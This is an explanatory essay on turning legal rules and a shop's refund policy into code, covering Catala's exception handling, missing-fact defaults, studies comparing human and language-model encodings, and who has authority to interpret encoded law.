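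Here is their code for the higher cap. The lines that begin with # are explanatory comments added here.

```
scope Section121Return:
  # Start from the ordinary cap of $250,000
  definition gain_cap equals person1.gain_cap
  # Paragraph (A) applies when all of these hold:
  rule paragraph_A_applies under condition
    # the couple file a joint tax return
    (return_data is JointReturn) and
    # at least one of them meets the ownership test
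    (person1.requirements_ownership_met or person2.requirements_ownership_met) and
    # both of them meet the use test
    (person1.requirements_usage_met and person2.requirements_usage_met) and
    # a recent sale doesn't disqualify person 1
    (not (paragraph_3_applies of person1.other_section_121a_sale)) and
    # or person 2
    (not (paragraph_3_applies of person2.other_section_121a_sale))
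  consequence fulfilled
  # In that case the higher cap replaces the ordinary one
  exception definition gain_cap under condition paragraph_A_applies
    consequence equals $500,000
```

A "scope" is roughly a function, a block of code that calculates results from inputs. This one defines `gain_cap` twice, and both definitions apply to a qualifying couple. The word `exception` gives priority to the $500,000 definition. Without it, the code would still compile, but the program would stop with a fatal error at the first qualifying couple. Merigoux and colleagues regard such an error as a sign that either the programmer made a mistake or the law has a fatal flaw.

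Internally, Catala turns each definition and its exceptions into a single expression, which the paper writes as:

$$\langle e_1, \ldots, e_n \mid e_{\text{just}} \;{:}{-}\; e_{\text{cons}} \rangle$$

The exceptions are $e_1$ to $e_n$. The base case has a condition, $e_{\text{just}}$, and a result, $e_{\text{cons}}$. The program evaluates the exceptions first:

- If two or more exceptions apply, it stops with a conflict error.
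- If exactly one applies, its value is the answer, and the program ignores the base case.
- If none applies and the base condition is true, the answer is the base result.
- If none applies and the base condition is false, the expression has no value.

An exception can have its own exceptions. The programmer labels each definition, and each exception gives the label of the definition it overrides, so the definitions form a tree. The designers first planned a more general system, in which the program would work out the ranking of definitions while it ran. They dropped it because it made the language nearly impossible to explain and the statutes they studied didn't need it.

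When rules conflict and none has priority, a Catala program halts, whereas defeasible deontic logic draws no conclusion. Halting is inconvenient for a tax office but useful, because it exposes a case nobody had considered. A check on an AI agent can halt in the same way, provided the surrounding software treats the halt as a refusal.

### What the compiler proof covers

Catala's compiler translates code into another language in several steps. The step its designers considered most delicate turns expressions with exceptions into ordinary functions like those in mainstream languages. Merigoux and colleagues used F\*, a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs), to prove this step correct, meaning that if the original expression produces a value, its translation produces the corresponding value. The proof is about 3,500 lines long and took one person about a month.

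The work also exposed a mistaken expectation that few people would have caught by reading the code. They had planned to prove that whenever the original program takes one step, its translation can take steps of its own to reach the translated result. This is false because the translation delays some calculations. They proved instead that the translations from before and after the step eventually reach a common form, which is enough to guarantee matching final values.

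The theorem covers one step of the translation, which is less than the phrase "proven compiler" suggests. The proof starts after the compiler has gathered scattered definitions and put them in order, and it omits some features of the language. The working compiler runs a separate version of the step, about 100 lines long, which its developers compared with the verified code by eye. According to the documentation of OCaml's *package catala*, the compiler now also produces Python, C and Java, but the 2021 theorem doesn't cover translation into any of them. COHUBICOL quotes a broader promise from the project's website than the theorem supports, that translated code is guaranteed to behave like the original.

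It also doesn't show that any particular program is free of conflicts. *Turning Catala into a Proof Platform for the Law* (Delaët, Merigoux and Fromherz, 2021) lists two properties that someone still has to prove for each program: that two exceptions never apply at once, and that every case gets an answer. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that can help look for failures. The tool runs a Catala program on sample inputs, records the conditions that decided each result, and uses them to find inputs that take a different path through the program.

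None of this concerns whether the code matches the statute. If a programmer misreads the statute and types $400,000, even a perfectly compiled program will apply the wrong cap to every couple.

### Clause 2, written twice

Clause 2 reads: "Personalised goods are not refundable, except where the seller made the error." In the style of section 11, it becomes a bar with an exception, and the refund rule checks that the bar is absent:

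```
the shop may refund order x
  if x meets clause 1
  and not [clause 2 bars a refund on x]

clause 2 bars a refund on x
  if the goods in x are personalised
  and not [the seller made the error in x]
```

In defeasible logic, each part of the policy becomes a separate rule, and a ranking settles the conflicts:

```
GENERAL:       if x meets clause 1
               then x is refundable

PERSONALISED:  if the goods in x are personalised
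               then x is not refundable

SELLER ERROR:  if x meets clause 1
               and the seller made the error in x
               then x is refundable

PERSONALISED outranks GENERAL
SELLER ERROR outranks PERSONALISED
```

The rule SELLER ERROR repeats the condition about clause 1. Without it, a mug with a misspelt name would be refundable even years after the 30-day limit. Some readers might think clause 2 allows such refunds, so the programmer has made a choice that the shop should know about.

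Suppose a customer telephones to order a mug with a photograph of her dog on it. The clerk passes the photograph to the workshop but leaves the "personalised" field blank. The shop makes the mug correctly. Ten days after delivery the customer changes her mind, and the agent proposes a refund. The mug is unused, so the order meets clause 1.

The section 11 version can't prove that the goods are personalised, because there is no record of it. It therefore can't show that clause 2 bars the refund, so it concludes that there is no bar and allows the refund. In the defeasible version, PERSONALISED doesn't apply because nobody has established its condition. GENERAL is then unopposed, so this version allows the refund too.

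Leaving the other fact blank has the opposite effect. If the shop knows that a mug is personalised but nobody has recorded whose error it was, both versions treat the seller as having made no error and block the refund. So a blank field favours the customer in one place and the shop in another, depending on how many times "not" precedes the condition, although nobody at the shop chose this result.

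In Catala, the result depends on how the programmer declares the fact. A condition defined by a rule is false until the rule makes it true, because Merigoux and colleagues believe law treats conditions this way. If personalisation were declared as such a condition, the refund would go through here too. Amounts, dates and other data have no default value, and a program stops if it reads one that is missing.

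### Giving "unknown" its own outcome

The Imperial program used negation as failure throughout but ran into this trouble much less often, partly because it asked the user about exceptions. Before confirming that Peter was a citizen, it asked whether he had ever renounced his citizenship or lost it by order, and the user answered no to both. When the program failed to prove an exception, a person had usually considered the point. A checker on a refund tool generally reads a database and the agent's request, and may have nobody to ask, so it may fail to prove an exception only because a clerk in a hurry didn't record the relevant fact.

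Mistakes also have different consequences. Assuming that no exception applies is a sensible default for benefits, because a family that meets the conditions shouldn't lose a benefit over a blank field about a rare disqualification, and the agency can correct the award when it learns more. A check that guards an action runs just before the action. If the missing fact turns up a week later, the program can withdraw its conclusion, but the shop has already paid the refund. A customer who understands the rules can also exploit this default to get a refund by keeping a disqualifying fact off the record.

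Treating every gap as a reason to refuse would be safer for the shop but unfair to customers with good claims. The better solution is a third outcome, in which the checker holds the refund and asks a person. For clause 2, the results for an order that meets clause 1 would be:

| Are the goods personalised? | Did the seller make the error? | Negation as failure | With an "unknown" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
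| No | Any answer, or no record | Refund | Refund |
| Yes | Yes | Refund | Refund |
| Yes | No | Block | Block |
| Yes | No record | Block | Ask a person |
| No record | Yes | Refund | Refund |
| No record | No, or no record | Refund | Ask a person |

The checker only needs to refer a gap to a person when the gap could change the answer. For example, if the seller made the error, the refund can proceed whether or not the goods are personalised.

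The programmer can get these results by doing what the Imperial team did for the abandoned baby, which is to replace each "not" with something that somebody has to establish:

```
clause 2 allows a refund on x
  if the shop has recorded that the goods in x are standard

clause 2 allows a refund on x
  if the shop has recorded that the seller made the error in x

clause 2 bars a refund on x
  if the shop has recorded that the goods in x are personalised
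  and the shop has recorded that the seller made no error in x

if neither result follows, ask a person
```

The last line still relies on a failure to prove something, but that failure now leads to a question instead of a payment. If the shop's records contradict each other, the rules can produce both results, and the checker should ask a person in that case too.

If half the shop's orders have a blank field, sending those cases to staff will create a long queue, and staff may start approving refunds without checking them. It would take less staff time to change the order form so that nobody can submit it without choosing "standard" or "personalised".

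Following Kowalski's idea, the shop can declare some conditions complete and still treat missing information about them as "no". If supervisors can approve refunds only by pressing a button that writes to a log, a refund with no log entry has no approval, and the checker can safely block it under clause 3. A blank "personalised" field doesn't show that a mug isn't personalised, because a clerk can take an order for a personalised mug without filling in the field.

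## Comparing independent encodings of the same rule

Clause 1 of the shop's policy allows a refund "within 30 days of delivery if the goods are unused, or if they are defective". This could mean that the 30-day limit covers every refund, or that a customer can return a defective kettle at any time. A programmer could easily notice only one of these readings and encode it without flagging the ambiguity. Rereading the clause won't help much, because the same person will probably read it the same way again.

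A second person who encodes the clause separately may read it differently, and the two programs will then give different answers about some orders. Researchers have tested this with students, legally trained coders and language models. Their encodings differed far more than one would expect from how clear the rules seem, although the lowest agreement scores are partly due to differences in naming and layout.

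### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, presented at a Stanford conference in 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, Greg Conti and John Nelson tested whether a seemingly clear-cut rule, a speed limit, leaves room for interpretation. Fifty-two programmers, each working alone, wrote a program to find the speeding violations in one recorded car journey and issue mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), and they had two weeks.

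All the groups used the same speed log, recorded by a Toyota Prius over an hour-long commute, and the same realistic set of speed limits, which the researchers had compiled by hand. Their instructions differed. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Another received a written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy, and an accompanying spoken briefing.

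*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, describes programs that ranged from issuing no speeding tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit. One reason for the gap is that human enforcement had never required anyone to decide how long a single offence lasts. An officer who stops a speeding car writes one ticket. A sensor keeps taking readings, so the programmer has to decide whether to count each reading as an offence or treat a run of them as one. If the sensor takes a reading every second and a car stays over the limit for a minute, one program could issue a single ticket and another could issue 60.

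Programmers also had to decide whether to tolerate slight speeding, as police officers usually do. This mattered for the recorded journey because hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control to it. Some students who had followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than any officer would. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The remaining programmer agreed only if allowed to build in a secret exemption.

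The researchers gave the groups different briefs, so the range from no tickets to one per reading is partly a result of the briefs and can't show exactly how far people would diverge on identical instructions. But the choice about how long an offence lasts doesn't depend on attitudes to leniency, and a programmer could make it without realising it was a choice. The shop's clause 3 leaves the same gap when an agent splits one refund into two.

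### Three coders and an agreed vocabulary

Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley asked three research assistants with legal training to encode the same rules. The assistants had already worked together on a project to encode Australian legislation, so they knew the encoding language and its conventions. In the first week, they couldn't talk to one another, and each spent up to seven and a half hours encoding four exceptions to copyright infringement: research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting.

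In the second week, the three first met for two hours to write a shared list of atoms. They then separately encoded three other sections of the Act, on the nature of copyright and its infringement. Witt and colleagues wanted to know whether agreeing on atoms first would make the encodings more alike.

The researchers measured similarity with a program that compared the text of the atoms and rules. The score for two coders is the number of items they share, divided by the average number of items each wrote. For example, if one coder writes 60 atoms, another writes 40 and they share five, the score is 5 divided by 50, or 10%. The researchers calculated the scores twice, before and after cleaning the files by hand. Cleaning meant correcting the format of names, removing words such as "the", putting verbs in the present tense and repairing rules that wouldn't run.

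| Average similarity between coders | Week 1, working alone | Week 2, after agreeing key atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, before cleaning | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, before cleaning | 0% | 1.01% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The first column shows that three trained people encoded the same four provisions and wrote no rule in common. But correcting names and formats raised the similarity of their atoms from about 4% to about 40%, so the coders had often chosen the same concept and named or formatted it differently.

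The participants also split the text at different levels of detail. For the research exception, one participant wrote a single atom for "the purpose of research or study". Another wrote eight, including atoms for a work produced for a course of study, a work produced for a course of research, and a work by someone lecturing in a course of study. None of the eight matches the text of the single atom, but Witt and colleagues could reconcile the two versions with one extra rule, under which any one of the eight establishes the purpose of research or study.

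The scores therefore don't reveal how often the encodings would reach different decisions. Clause 1 shows how badly text can mislead here. Below are three ways to write it:

```
VERSION 1:  refund if within 30 days and (unused or defective)

VERSION 2:  refund if within 30 days and unused
            refund if within 30 days and defective

VERSION 3:  refund if (within 30 days and unused) or defective
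```

Versions 1 and 2 always give the same answer, while versions 1 and 3 sometimes give different ones. But both pairs score 100% for atoms and 0% for rules, because the versions in each pair share all their atoms and none of their rules.

The two weeks aren't directly comparable, because Witt and colleagues changed the provisions so that participants wouldn't simply become familiar with the text. The rise in the second week may have occurred just because the later sections were easier to encode alike. The participants had also drawn up a list of atoms together, so they would be expected to use the atoms on it. With three participants, one unusual coder can move every average. One probably did in the first week, writing 106 atoms when the others wrote 60 and 47. Witt and colleagues accept that their results don't generalise to other coders.

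Even so, a shared list of atoms is useful regardless of the percentages. If two encodings take the same facts as input, anyone can run them on the same cases and see where their answers differ.

### Finding every case that separates two encodings

A person can do this by hand with three atoms, because there are only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of facts. The first reading of clause 1, encoding A, is "within 30 days and (unused or defective)", and the second, encoding B, is "(within 30 days and unused) or defective".

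| Within 30 days? | Unused? | Defective? | Encoding A | Encoding B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Refund | Refund |
| Yes | Yes | No | Refund | Refund |
| Yes | No | Yes | Refund | Refund |
| Yes | No | No | No refund | No refund |
| No | Yes | Yes | No refund | **Refund** |
| No | Yes | No | No refund | No refund |
| No | No | Yes | No refund | **Refund** |
| No | No | No | No refund | No refund |

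The encodings differ on two of the eight patterns. Both are late requests for defective goods, one where the goods have been used and one where they haven't. The encodings therefore differ exactly when the request is late and the goods are defective.

Logicians have an operator for this comparison. The exclusive-or of two statements, written ⊕, is true when exactly one of them is true. With $t$ for "within 30 days", $u$ for "unused" and $d$ for "defective", and with ∧, ∨ and ¬ for "and", "or" and "not":

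$$A = t \land (u \lor d) \qquad B = (t \land u) \lor d \qquad A \oplus B = \lnot t \land d$$

A table quickly becomes impractical because each extra atom doubles its length, and 20 atoms produce more than a million rows. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, avoid the table by using a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true and can establish that none exist. Applied to clause 1, their procedure would work as follows:

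1. The solver looks for any facts that make $A \oplus B$ true. Suppose it finds a request that is late, for goods that are unused and defective.
2. The procedure tries dropping each fact in turn. Without "unused", the encodings still differ whatever the state of the goods, so that fact goes. Without "late", they might agree, because both allow a refund on defective goods within 30 days, so that fact stays. "Defective" stays too, since both encodings refuse a late refund on sound goods.
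3. The procedure records what is left, "late and defective", as a minimal disagreement. The technical name is a prime implicant.
4. The solver searches again, ignoring every case that the recorded condition covers. Here it finds nothing, so the list is complete.

The last step makes this stronger than testing sample orders. Someone who tests a dozen orders may never think to include a faulty item returned late, but the solver can't finish until it has covered every pattern on which the encodings differ.

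Clause 2 gives a slightly longer list. The defeasible version of that clause allowed a refund for the seller's error only if the order also met clause 1. Suppose a second programmer thinks that the seller's error is enough by itself, and both use encoding A for clause 1. There are now five atoms and 32 patterns. The two programmers disagree on five of these, which reduce to two conditions:

- The goods are personalised, the seller made the error, and the request is late.
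- The goods are personalised, the seller made the error, and the goods are used but not defective.

A person has to check the second condition. A mug with a misspelt name might count as defective because of the misspelling, and then few orders could meet the condition. The solver has no information about how the atoms relate to one another, so it can list combinations that would never arise, and somebody has to discard them.

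### Matching encodings that don't share atoms

Vernie and Grabmair wanted to compare encodings whose writers had never agreed on a vocabulary. Each encoding is a tree with a legal consequence, such as "this practice is prohibited", at the top. The conditions for that consequence are below it, joined by "and" or "or" and sometimes negated, and they can have their own conditions below them. Two such trees may use different words throughout and divide the same concept into different parts.

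A language model first groups nodes from different trees that express the same concept. The comparison of each pair of trees then goes down only to the lowest concepts they share and treats those as atoms.

Vernie and Grabmair illustrate this with an invented rule on keeping personal data. An organisation may keep the data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The rule lists two grounds, an expired retention period and a request for erasure, without "and" or "or" between them. One encoding requires deletion if either ground applies, while the other requires it only if both do. The second encoding also divides "request for erasure" into the channels through which a person can make one. The first doesn't, so the comparison ignores the channels and treats the request as an atom.

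If we ignore the channels, the encodings disagree whenever there is a legal basis and exactly one ground applies. There are two minimal disagreements, and a model turns each into a short scenario for a lawyer to judge. In one, a hospital's retention period for a patient's records ended last month and the patient hasn't asked for erasure. The lawyer has to decide whether the hospital may keep the records.

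Vernie and Grabmair call the share of a tree that enters the comparison its coverage. In the example, the comparison includes all five nodes of the first tree and five of the seven in the second. The pair's coverage is the geometric mean of the two shares, $\sqrt{1 \times 5/7}$, or about 0.85. Low coverage makes agreement meaningless. If two encodings share only the node "a refund is due", they will seem to agree perfectly, because the comparison has removed everything they might disagree about.

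The matching is the least reliable step. There is no correct answer to score it against, since two lawyers matching the same nodes would probably differ as well. Vernie and Grabmair instead tested whether a model would match the same trees consistently, running three candidates five times each on three provisions. Only Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent on all three provisions, so they used it, while acknowledging that a model can make the same mistake every time. When they inspected its matches, they found them mostly accurate, but it sometimes failed to match nodes that they thought belonged together. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote some of the encodings and all of the stories, so if it misread a provision, the error could affect every stage.

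### Nine language models and ten provisions

In the main study, nine language models each encoded the same ten provisions of EU law, including articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act. Vernie and Grabmair chose provisions that had several nested conditions, ended in a yes-or-no consequence and didn't depend heavily on other laws. The 90 encodings gave 360 pairs in which both models had encoded the same provision, and 304 of those pairs remained after Vernie and Grabmair excluded any with coverage below 0.4.

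Roughly half of the remaining pairs were logically equivalent, meaning they gave the same answer on every pattern of facts the comparison covered. The other half had between one and 58,283 minimal disagreements per pair. Most of the disagreements within a pair were small variations on a few patterns, so the largest counts don't reflect that many separate disputes about the law. Vernie and Grabmair grouped the disagreements and set a limit of 25 cases per provision, which left 148 cases to turn into stories.

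The amount of structure two encodings shared barely predicted how often they disagreed. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of disagreements was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even among the quarter of pairs with the highest coverage, only 42% were equivalent. This fits the two readings of clause 1, which share every atom but place the brackets differently. A reviewer who sees the same headings in the same order in two encodings therefore learns little about whether they produce the same decisions.

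David Graus found something similar with a different method in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*. Graus compared model-written encodings with a human-made one and measured the share of input combinations on which both gave the same result. Some encodings closely resembled the human version in structure but often gave different results. This test requires a trusted encoding to compare with, which a shop encoding its policy for the first time doesn't have.

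Gemini 3.1 Pro's encodings differed from the other model's in 71% of its pairs, and Qwen 3.5's did in 32%. These rates don't rank the models by quality, because a model whose encodings differ from all the others may be the only one that is correct.

The clearest result concerns Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans certain systems that sort people by their biometric data to infer characteristics such as race. The ban doesn't cover the labelling or filtering of "lawfully acquired biometric datasets", and the same sentence also exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the story written for this disagreement, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their facial geometry. The encodings from Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 prohibit the system, while those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5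 allow it. The encoding from the ninth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had no matching fork at that point.

Four of the encodings allow the system and treat law enforcement as a separate exemption. The four that prohibit it also require the police to have acquired the data lawfully. In both the Act and the shop's policy, a condition near the start of a phrase may or may not apply to what follows a later "or". Lawyers also dispute the Act's sentence. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues that the wording supports a narrower reading. Newer models may make fewer outright mistakes than these nine, but only someone with authority over the text can settle what a sentence means when informed people disagree about it.

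Other disagreements came from plain errors. The EU's directive on unfair contract terms protects consumers against unfair terms that they didn't individually negotiate. A business that claims it negotiated a standard term has to prove it. In the test story, a gym manager at a sign-up meeting makes up a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500, and later can't show that the customer negotiated it. Kimi K2.5's encoding counted a term as not negotiated only if the business had both drafted it in advance and failed to prove negotiation. Because the manager had improvised the clause, the encoding classified it as fair. The encodings by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 treated either fact as sufficient, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct.

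The same example contains a mistake that the comparison could not have found. Under the directive, a term always counts as not negotiated if it was drafted in advance and the consumer therefore couldn't influence it, but this isn't the only way for a term to count. Kimi and GLM both encoded this condition as the full definition. Because their encodings agreed on that point, the exclusive-or was false there and the solver found no difference. Vernie and Grabmair found the error by reading the encodings against the directive. GLM had also reached the right result in the gym case while encoding part of the rule wrongly, so a correct result in one case is weak evidence that the encoding is correct.

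Shared errors may be fairly common in this setting. Vernie and Grabmair gave every model the same instructions and only the text of one article, without the official guidelines, case law or neighbouring articles that a lawyer would consult. If a definition elsewhere in the regulation changes the meaning of a word, every model that doesn't already know the definition will miss the change. Nguyen and colleagues also had models encode parts of the GDPR in 2026, and checked the results with a panel of other models and then with people. According to Vernie and Grabmair's summary of that work, most failures came from how the models had abstracted the text, and few from faulty logic.

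### When most encoders are wrong

Agreement between encodings can also be used to choose among them. In 2024, Li and colleagues had models write several formal versions of one mathematical statement and took equivalence between versions as a sign of a good translation. An experiment with human teams shows why this method is risky for law, although the usual lack of an answer key makes it appealing.

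In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) had 15 teams turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a web tool that asks people about their debts and advises them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy doesn't cancel, including debts for fraud, domestic support such as child support, and certain educational debts. Bankruptcy can cancel those educational debts if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Nobody disputes that courts assess each debt separately, so the researchers had a correct answer to compare the tools with, which the studies of copyright and EU law lacked.

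Only two of the 15 tools handled the three kinds of debt correctly. Several teams concluded that someone who owed money for fraud could escape the debt by enrolling in school or taking out a student loan. One programmer said this didn't seem right, but thought the text provided for it. Other teams decided that anyone who had ever paid child support couldn't file for bankruptcy. Their tools showed no further questions once a user mentioned child support, so a user who also had student loans never learned that the loans might be canceled for hardship.

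The 13 faulty tools didn't all contain the same fault, so comparing them would have exposed many of the errors. But separate teams also arrived at the same wrong reading, so choosing the most common answer could easily have meant choosing a wrong one. Working independently keeps teams from copying one another's mistakes, but a badly laid-out list can still mislead several of them in the same way.

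Having a law student on the team made little visible difference. One of the six mixed teams produced a correct tool, as did one of the nine teams without a law student. Escher and colleagues had too few teams to show that legal expertise has no effect, but they do show that adding a lawyer isn't enough to ensure a correct tool. Law students who explained the statute generally explained it correctly, and the errors arose afterwards. The law students passed on their designs as outlines or flowcharts, which often left out what should happen to someone with two kinds of debt. The computer scientists followed the written outline even when their partners corrected it aloud. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

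In both successful teams, the members kept checking each other's understanding. In one, a computer scientist thought that the provisions on fraud and child support were connected. Their teammate found an explanation on a consumer law website, and the two argued until they agreed that each debt should be treated separately. In the other team, the law student read out court decisions and learned enough about the code to write instructions that resembled it. By contrast, pairs of computer scientists who divided up the legal research tended to accept what their partner reported, because they had not both read the same material and formed their own views.

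Encodings of "undue hardship" varied more. Among the teams without a law student, one left the phrase out, which made every educational debt impossible to cancel, six repeated it for the user to interpret, and two borrowed a definition from disability law. Five of the six mixed teams replaced it with a more precise test, and all five tests were stricter than the one courts apply. For instance, many of the law students replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line. If two encoders both choose the poverty line, their encodings will agree on every case but deny some borrowers relief that a judge would have granted.

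The computer scientists trusted their tools far more than the law students did. Escher and colleagues asked participants whether court clerks without legal training could use their tool to decide real cases, and 15 of the 19 computer scientists said yes. All six law students said no, though four were willing to put the tool on a public advice website. The participants were students who had at most five hours, so their error rate is probably higher than an experienced tax software company's would be. Their working conditions were closer to those of a weekend hackathon, or of a small company that gives one developer an afternoon to do the job.

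### Arranging a comparison for the refund policy

A language model can now write the shop a second encoding in minutes. It is less clear how the shop should set up the comparison, because the steps that make two encodings easy to compare can also hide their differences.

Agreeing on atoms first can hide a disagreement between encoders. If both use an atom called "within 30 days", the solver can compare everything built on it. But suppose a customer asks for a refund on day 29 and the agent issues it on day 31. One encoder may count to the date of the request and the other to the date of the payment. The shared name hides this difference, just as the matching step in Vernie and Grabmair's method hides any differences below the lowest shared concept. The encoders could agree on the names of the atoms but separately write down how to establish each one from the shop's records. The shop would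 then compare these definitions as well as the rules.

A comparison can also miss differences in how encodings handle missing information. The previous section gave two treatments of clause 2, one that assumes a blank "personalised" field means "no" and one that refers the question to a person. Both give the same answer whenever the shop has recorded every fact, so a comparison that allows only true and false would find them equivalent. But they differ on the mug with the dog's photograph, where the field is blank. To detect this, the comparison has to treat "recorded as personalised" and "recorded as standard" as separate atoms, so that both can be false at once.

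The choice of encoders also matters because two runs of one model, or two developers who sit together, are likely to interpret the rule the same way. A supervisor who has spent years answering complaints is more likely to know that customers return faulty kettles in the sixth week. The supervisor doesn't need to write code, only to decide a list of short cases before seeing the programs' results. The list should include some cases on which the encodings agree, such as the request on day 29, because the solver only picks out cases on which they differ.

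## Who decides what an encoded rule means

Encodings A and B of clause 1 still differ on one case, a late request for a refund on defective goods. A refuses the refund and B pays it. Writing more encodings wouldn't settle the dispute, because a majority of programmers has no more right than one programmer to decide what the shop owes a customer. Someone needs the authority to interpret the clause, and staff and customers need to know who that is before the checker starts blocking refunds.

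Courts traditionally decide what a statute means. This is awkward for anyone who runs encoded law, because courts rule on only a few disputes, often years after the event, and in the meantime the code determines the outcome of every other case.

### Why a coder's reading is provisional

Jeffrey Barnes of La Trobe Law School explains the role of courts in his chapter of Barnes, Casanovas and colleagues' *Comments on Cracking The Code* (2020), a response to a draft of the OECD's report. A statute is incomplete by itself, so a lawyer interprets a provision by reading it with the rest of the Act, other Acts and judge-made law, and then applies it to events that the drafter may never have imagined. Barnes quotes an English judge who called judges the "finishers, refiners and polishers" of legislation. Better wording reduces the need for interpretation but doesn't remove it. Barnes compares rules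 as code with the campaign for plain language in statutes, which improved the legal system but never made the law certain.

Barnes also warns against exaggerating the point, since officials and lawyers do most of the interpreting and courts do only a small share. Australia's High Court has said that the legal meaning of a provision is ordinarily its grammatical meaning, so a programmer who encodes the grammatical meaning will often be right.

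Much like a benefits officer, a programmer who encodes a rule has to adopt some reading of it to process cases, and a court can later reject that reading. According to Diver, Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes, researchers in New Zealand, therefore want people to think of encodings as interpretations of the law rather than translations.

Diver thinks the comparison with other interpreters fails once the code is running. Lawyers often misread statutes, but a client can see that a lawyer's letter is an opinion and ask for another. Someone using a benefits website sees a form and a result, and may not realise that anyone interpreted the law. The people who wrote the code also decided which cases can go to a human. Diver cites a Child Poverty Action Group report on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, which found that the system's rules differed from the legislation in places.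 The system also left officials no room for workarounds, such as accepting a claim early where fairness called for it.

Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar, raised a similar concern in a 2022 keynote published by COHUBICOL. She doesn't defend the present arrangements, in which agencies write policy rules behind closed doors, increasingly as algorithms, and people can't easily contest rules they haven't seen. Published code might improve on that, but if the agency's code also settles what the law means, people will have less room to dispute that meaning in court.

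### Five ways to rank code against text

The seriousness of a wrong reading depends on the code's legal standing. There are at least five possibilities:

| Standing of the code | If text and code conflict | Who can correct the code |
|---|---|---|
| Private aid | The text prevails, and whoever relied on the code bears the risk | The developer |
| Official guidance | The text prevails, though a court may take the code into account | The body that issued it |
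| Binding on the agency | The agency honours results that favour the citizen, and courts still apply the text | The agency, for future cases, or after a court ruling |
| Enacted beside the text | A court has to reconcile the two, unless the statute ranks them | The legislature |
| Enacted instead of the text | There is no separate text, so a coding error is the law | The legislature |

Most projects aim for one of the first two. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office, in *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026), expects that legislators will never enact code as law, and proposes layers of unofficial and semi-official versions instead. Its example is the law on how banks must screen customers for sanctions and money laundering. The drafting office would publish only the logical structure explicit in the legislation's text. The regulator would publish a fuller version with its own view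 of what the law requires, and accept that a court might disagree. A software firm would then add the bank's policies and systems. Each layer is more useful to the bank's staff than the one before, but also more likely to contain something a court would reject.

Official guidance carries less legal weight than its name suggests. Jeffrey Barnes considers whether courts might treat official code like the explanatory memorandum that accompanies a bill, but finds it closer to the worked examples in some statutes, because both give answers while a memorandum gives background. If an example contradicts its rule, the rule prevails. A court would also have to attribute the program's answer to Parliament, which is difficult if the members who voted for the bill couldn't follow the code. If the government wrote the code after the Act had passed, a court would regard it as self-serving and ignore it.

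A rule that code binds the agency would protect people who relied on the code. Without one, they may have little protection, as an Australian taxpayer named Pintarich discovered. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter, produced from a computer template, agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, including estimated interest, if he paid by 30 January. He paid in time. The tax office then claimed about A$335,000 in interest, because the official who had keyed in the details hadn't read the letter and had never decided to waive anything. In 2018 a majority of the Federal Court agreed with the tax office, holding that a decision needs a mental process as well as an outward sign of it, and that nobody had gone through that process. Louis de Koker, who tells the story in Barnes and colleagues, wants agencies to accept formal responsibility for coding errors before they use the code. An agency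 usually can't promise to disregard a statute, though, so a legislature would probably have to authorise any promise to honour code that is more generous than the Act.

Countries that enact laws in more than one language offer a precedent for enacting code beside the text. Canada's English and French versions have equal authority, and when they differ, courts look for a meaning that fits both. If one version is ambiguous and the other is clear, the shared meaning is normally the clear one, though courts also check it against what the legislature intended. Code is nearly always the clearer version. Suppose an Act sets a period of "two years" and the code beside it uses 730 days. A court would tend to settle on 730 days, whether or not the legislature had considered leap years. Giving the code and the text equal authority could therefore lead courts to favor the programmer's reading.

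The critics agree most strongly that code should not replace the legal text. Jeffrey Barnes can't see how authoritative code would be feasible. In Australia, a law that stopped courts from interpreting it for themselves would breach the separation of powers. Even where such a law was constitutional, somebody would still have to decide what to do about a programming error or a conflict with another section. In the report summarised in the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021), Barraclough, Fraser and Curtis Barnes likewise oppose enacting code, arguing that it would undermine the judiciary and give the executive too much power. But they favour computational models that remain subordinate to written law, and would use the method to redraft New Zealand's main planning statute.

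Diver adds a practical difficulty. If a judge fills a gap in enacted code with an ordinary written judgment, a programmer, probably one who works for the government, then has to turn that judgment into code. Doing so involves interpreting it, so the final say moves back from the court to the programmer. The same thing happens, less visibly, when an agency updates unofficial code after losing a case.

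### One official reading or many

In 2020, the OECD proposed official code to replace everyone's separate translations of the law into code. Its *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) builds on that proposal and now describes the code as shared infrastructure that AI systems could also use. The legal text would stay binding. The code would not decide individual cases, and it would keep matters of interpretation and discretion visible.

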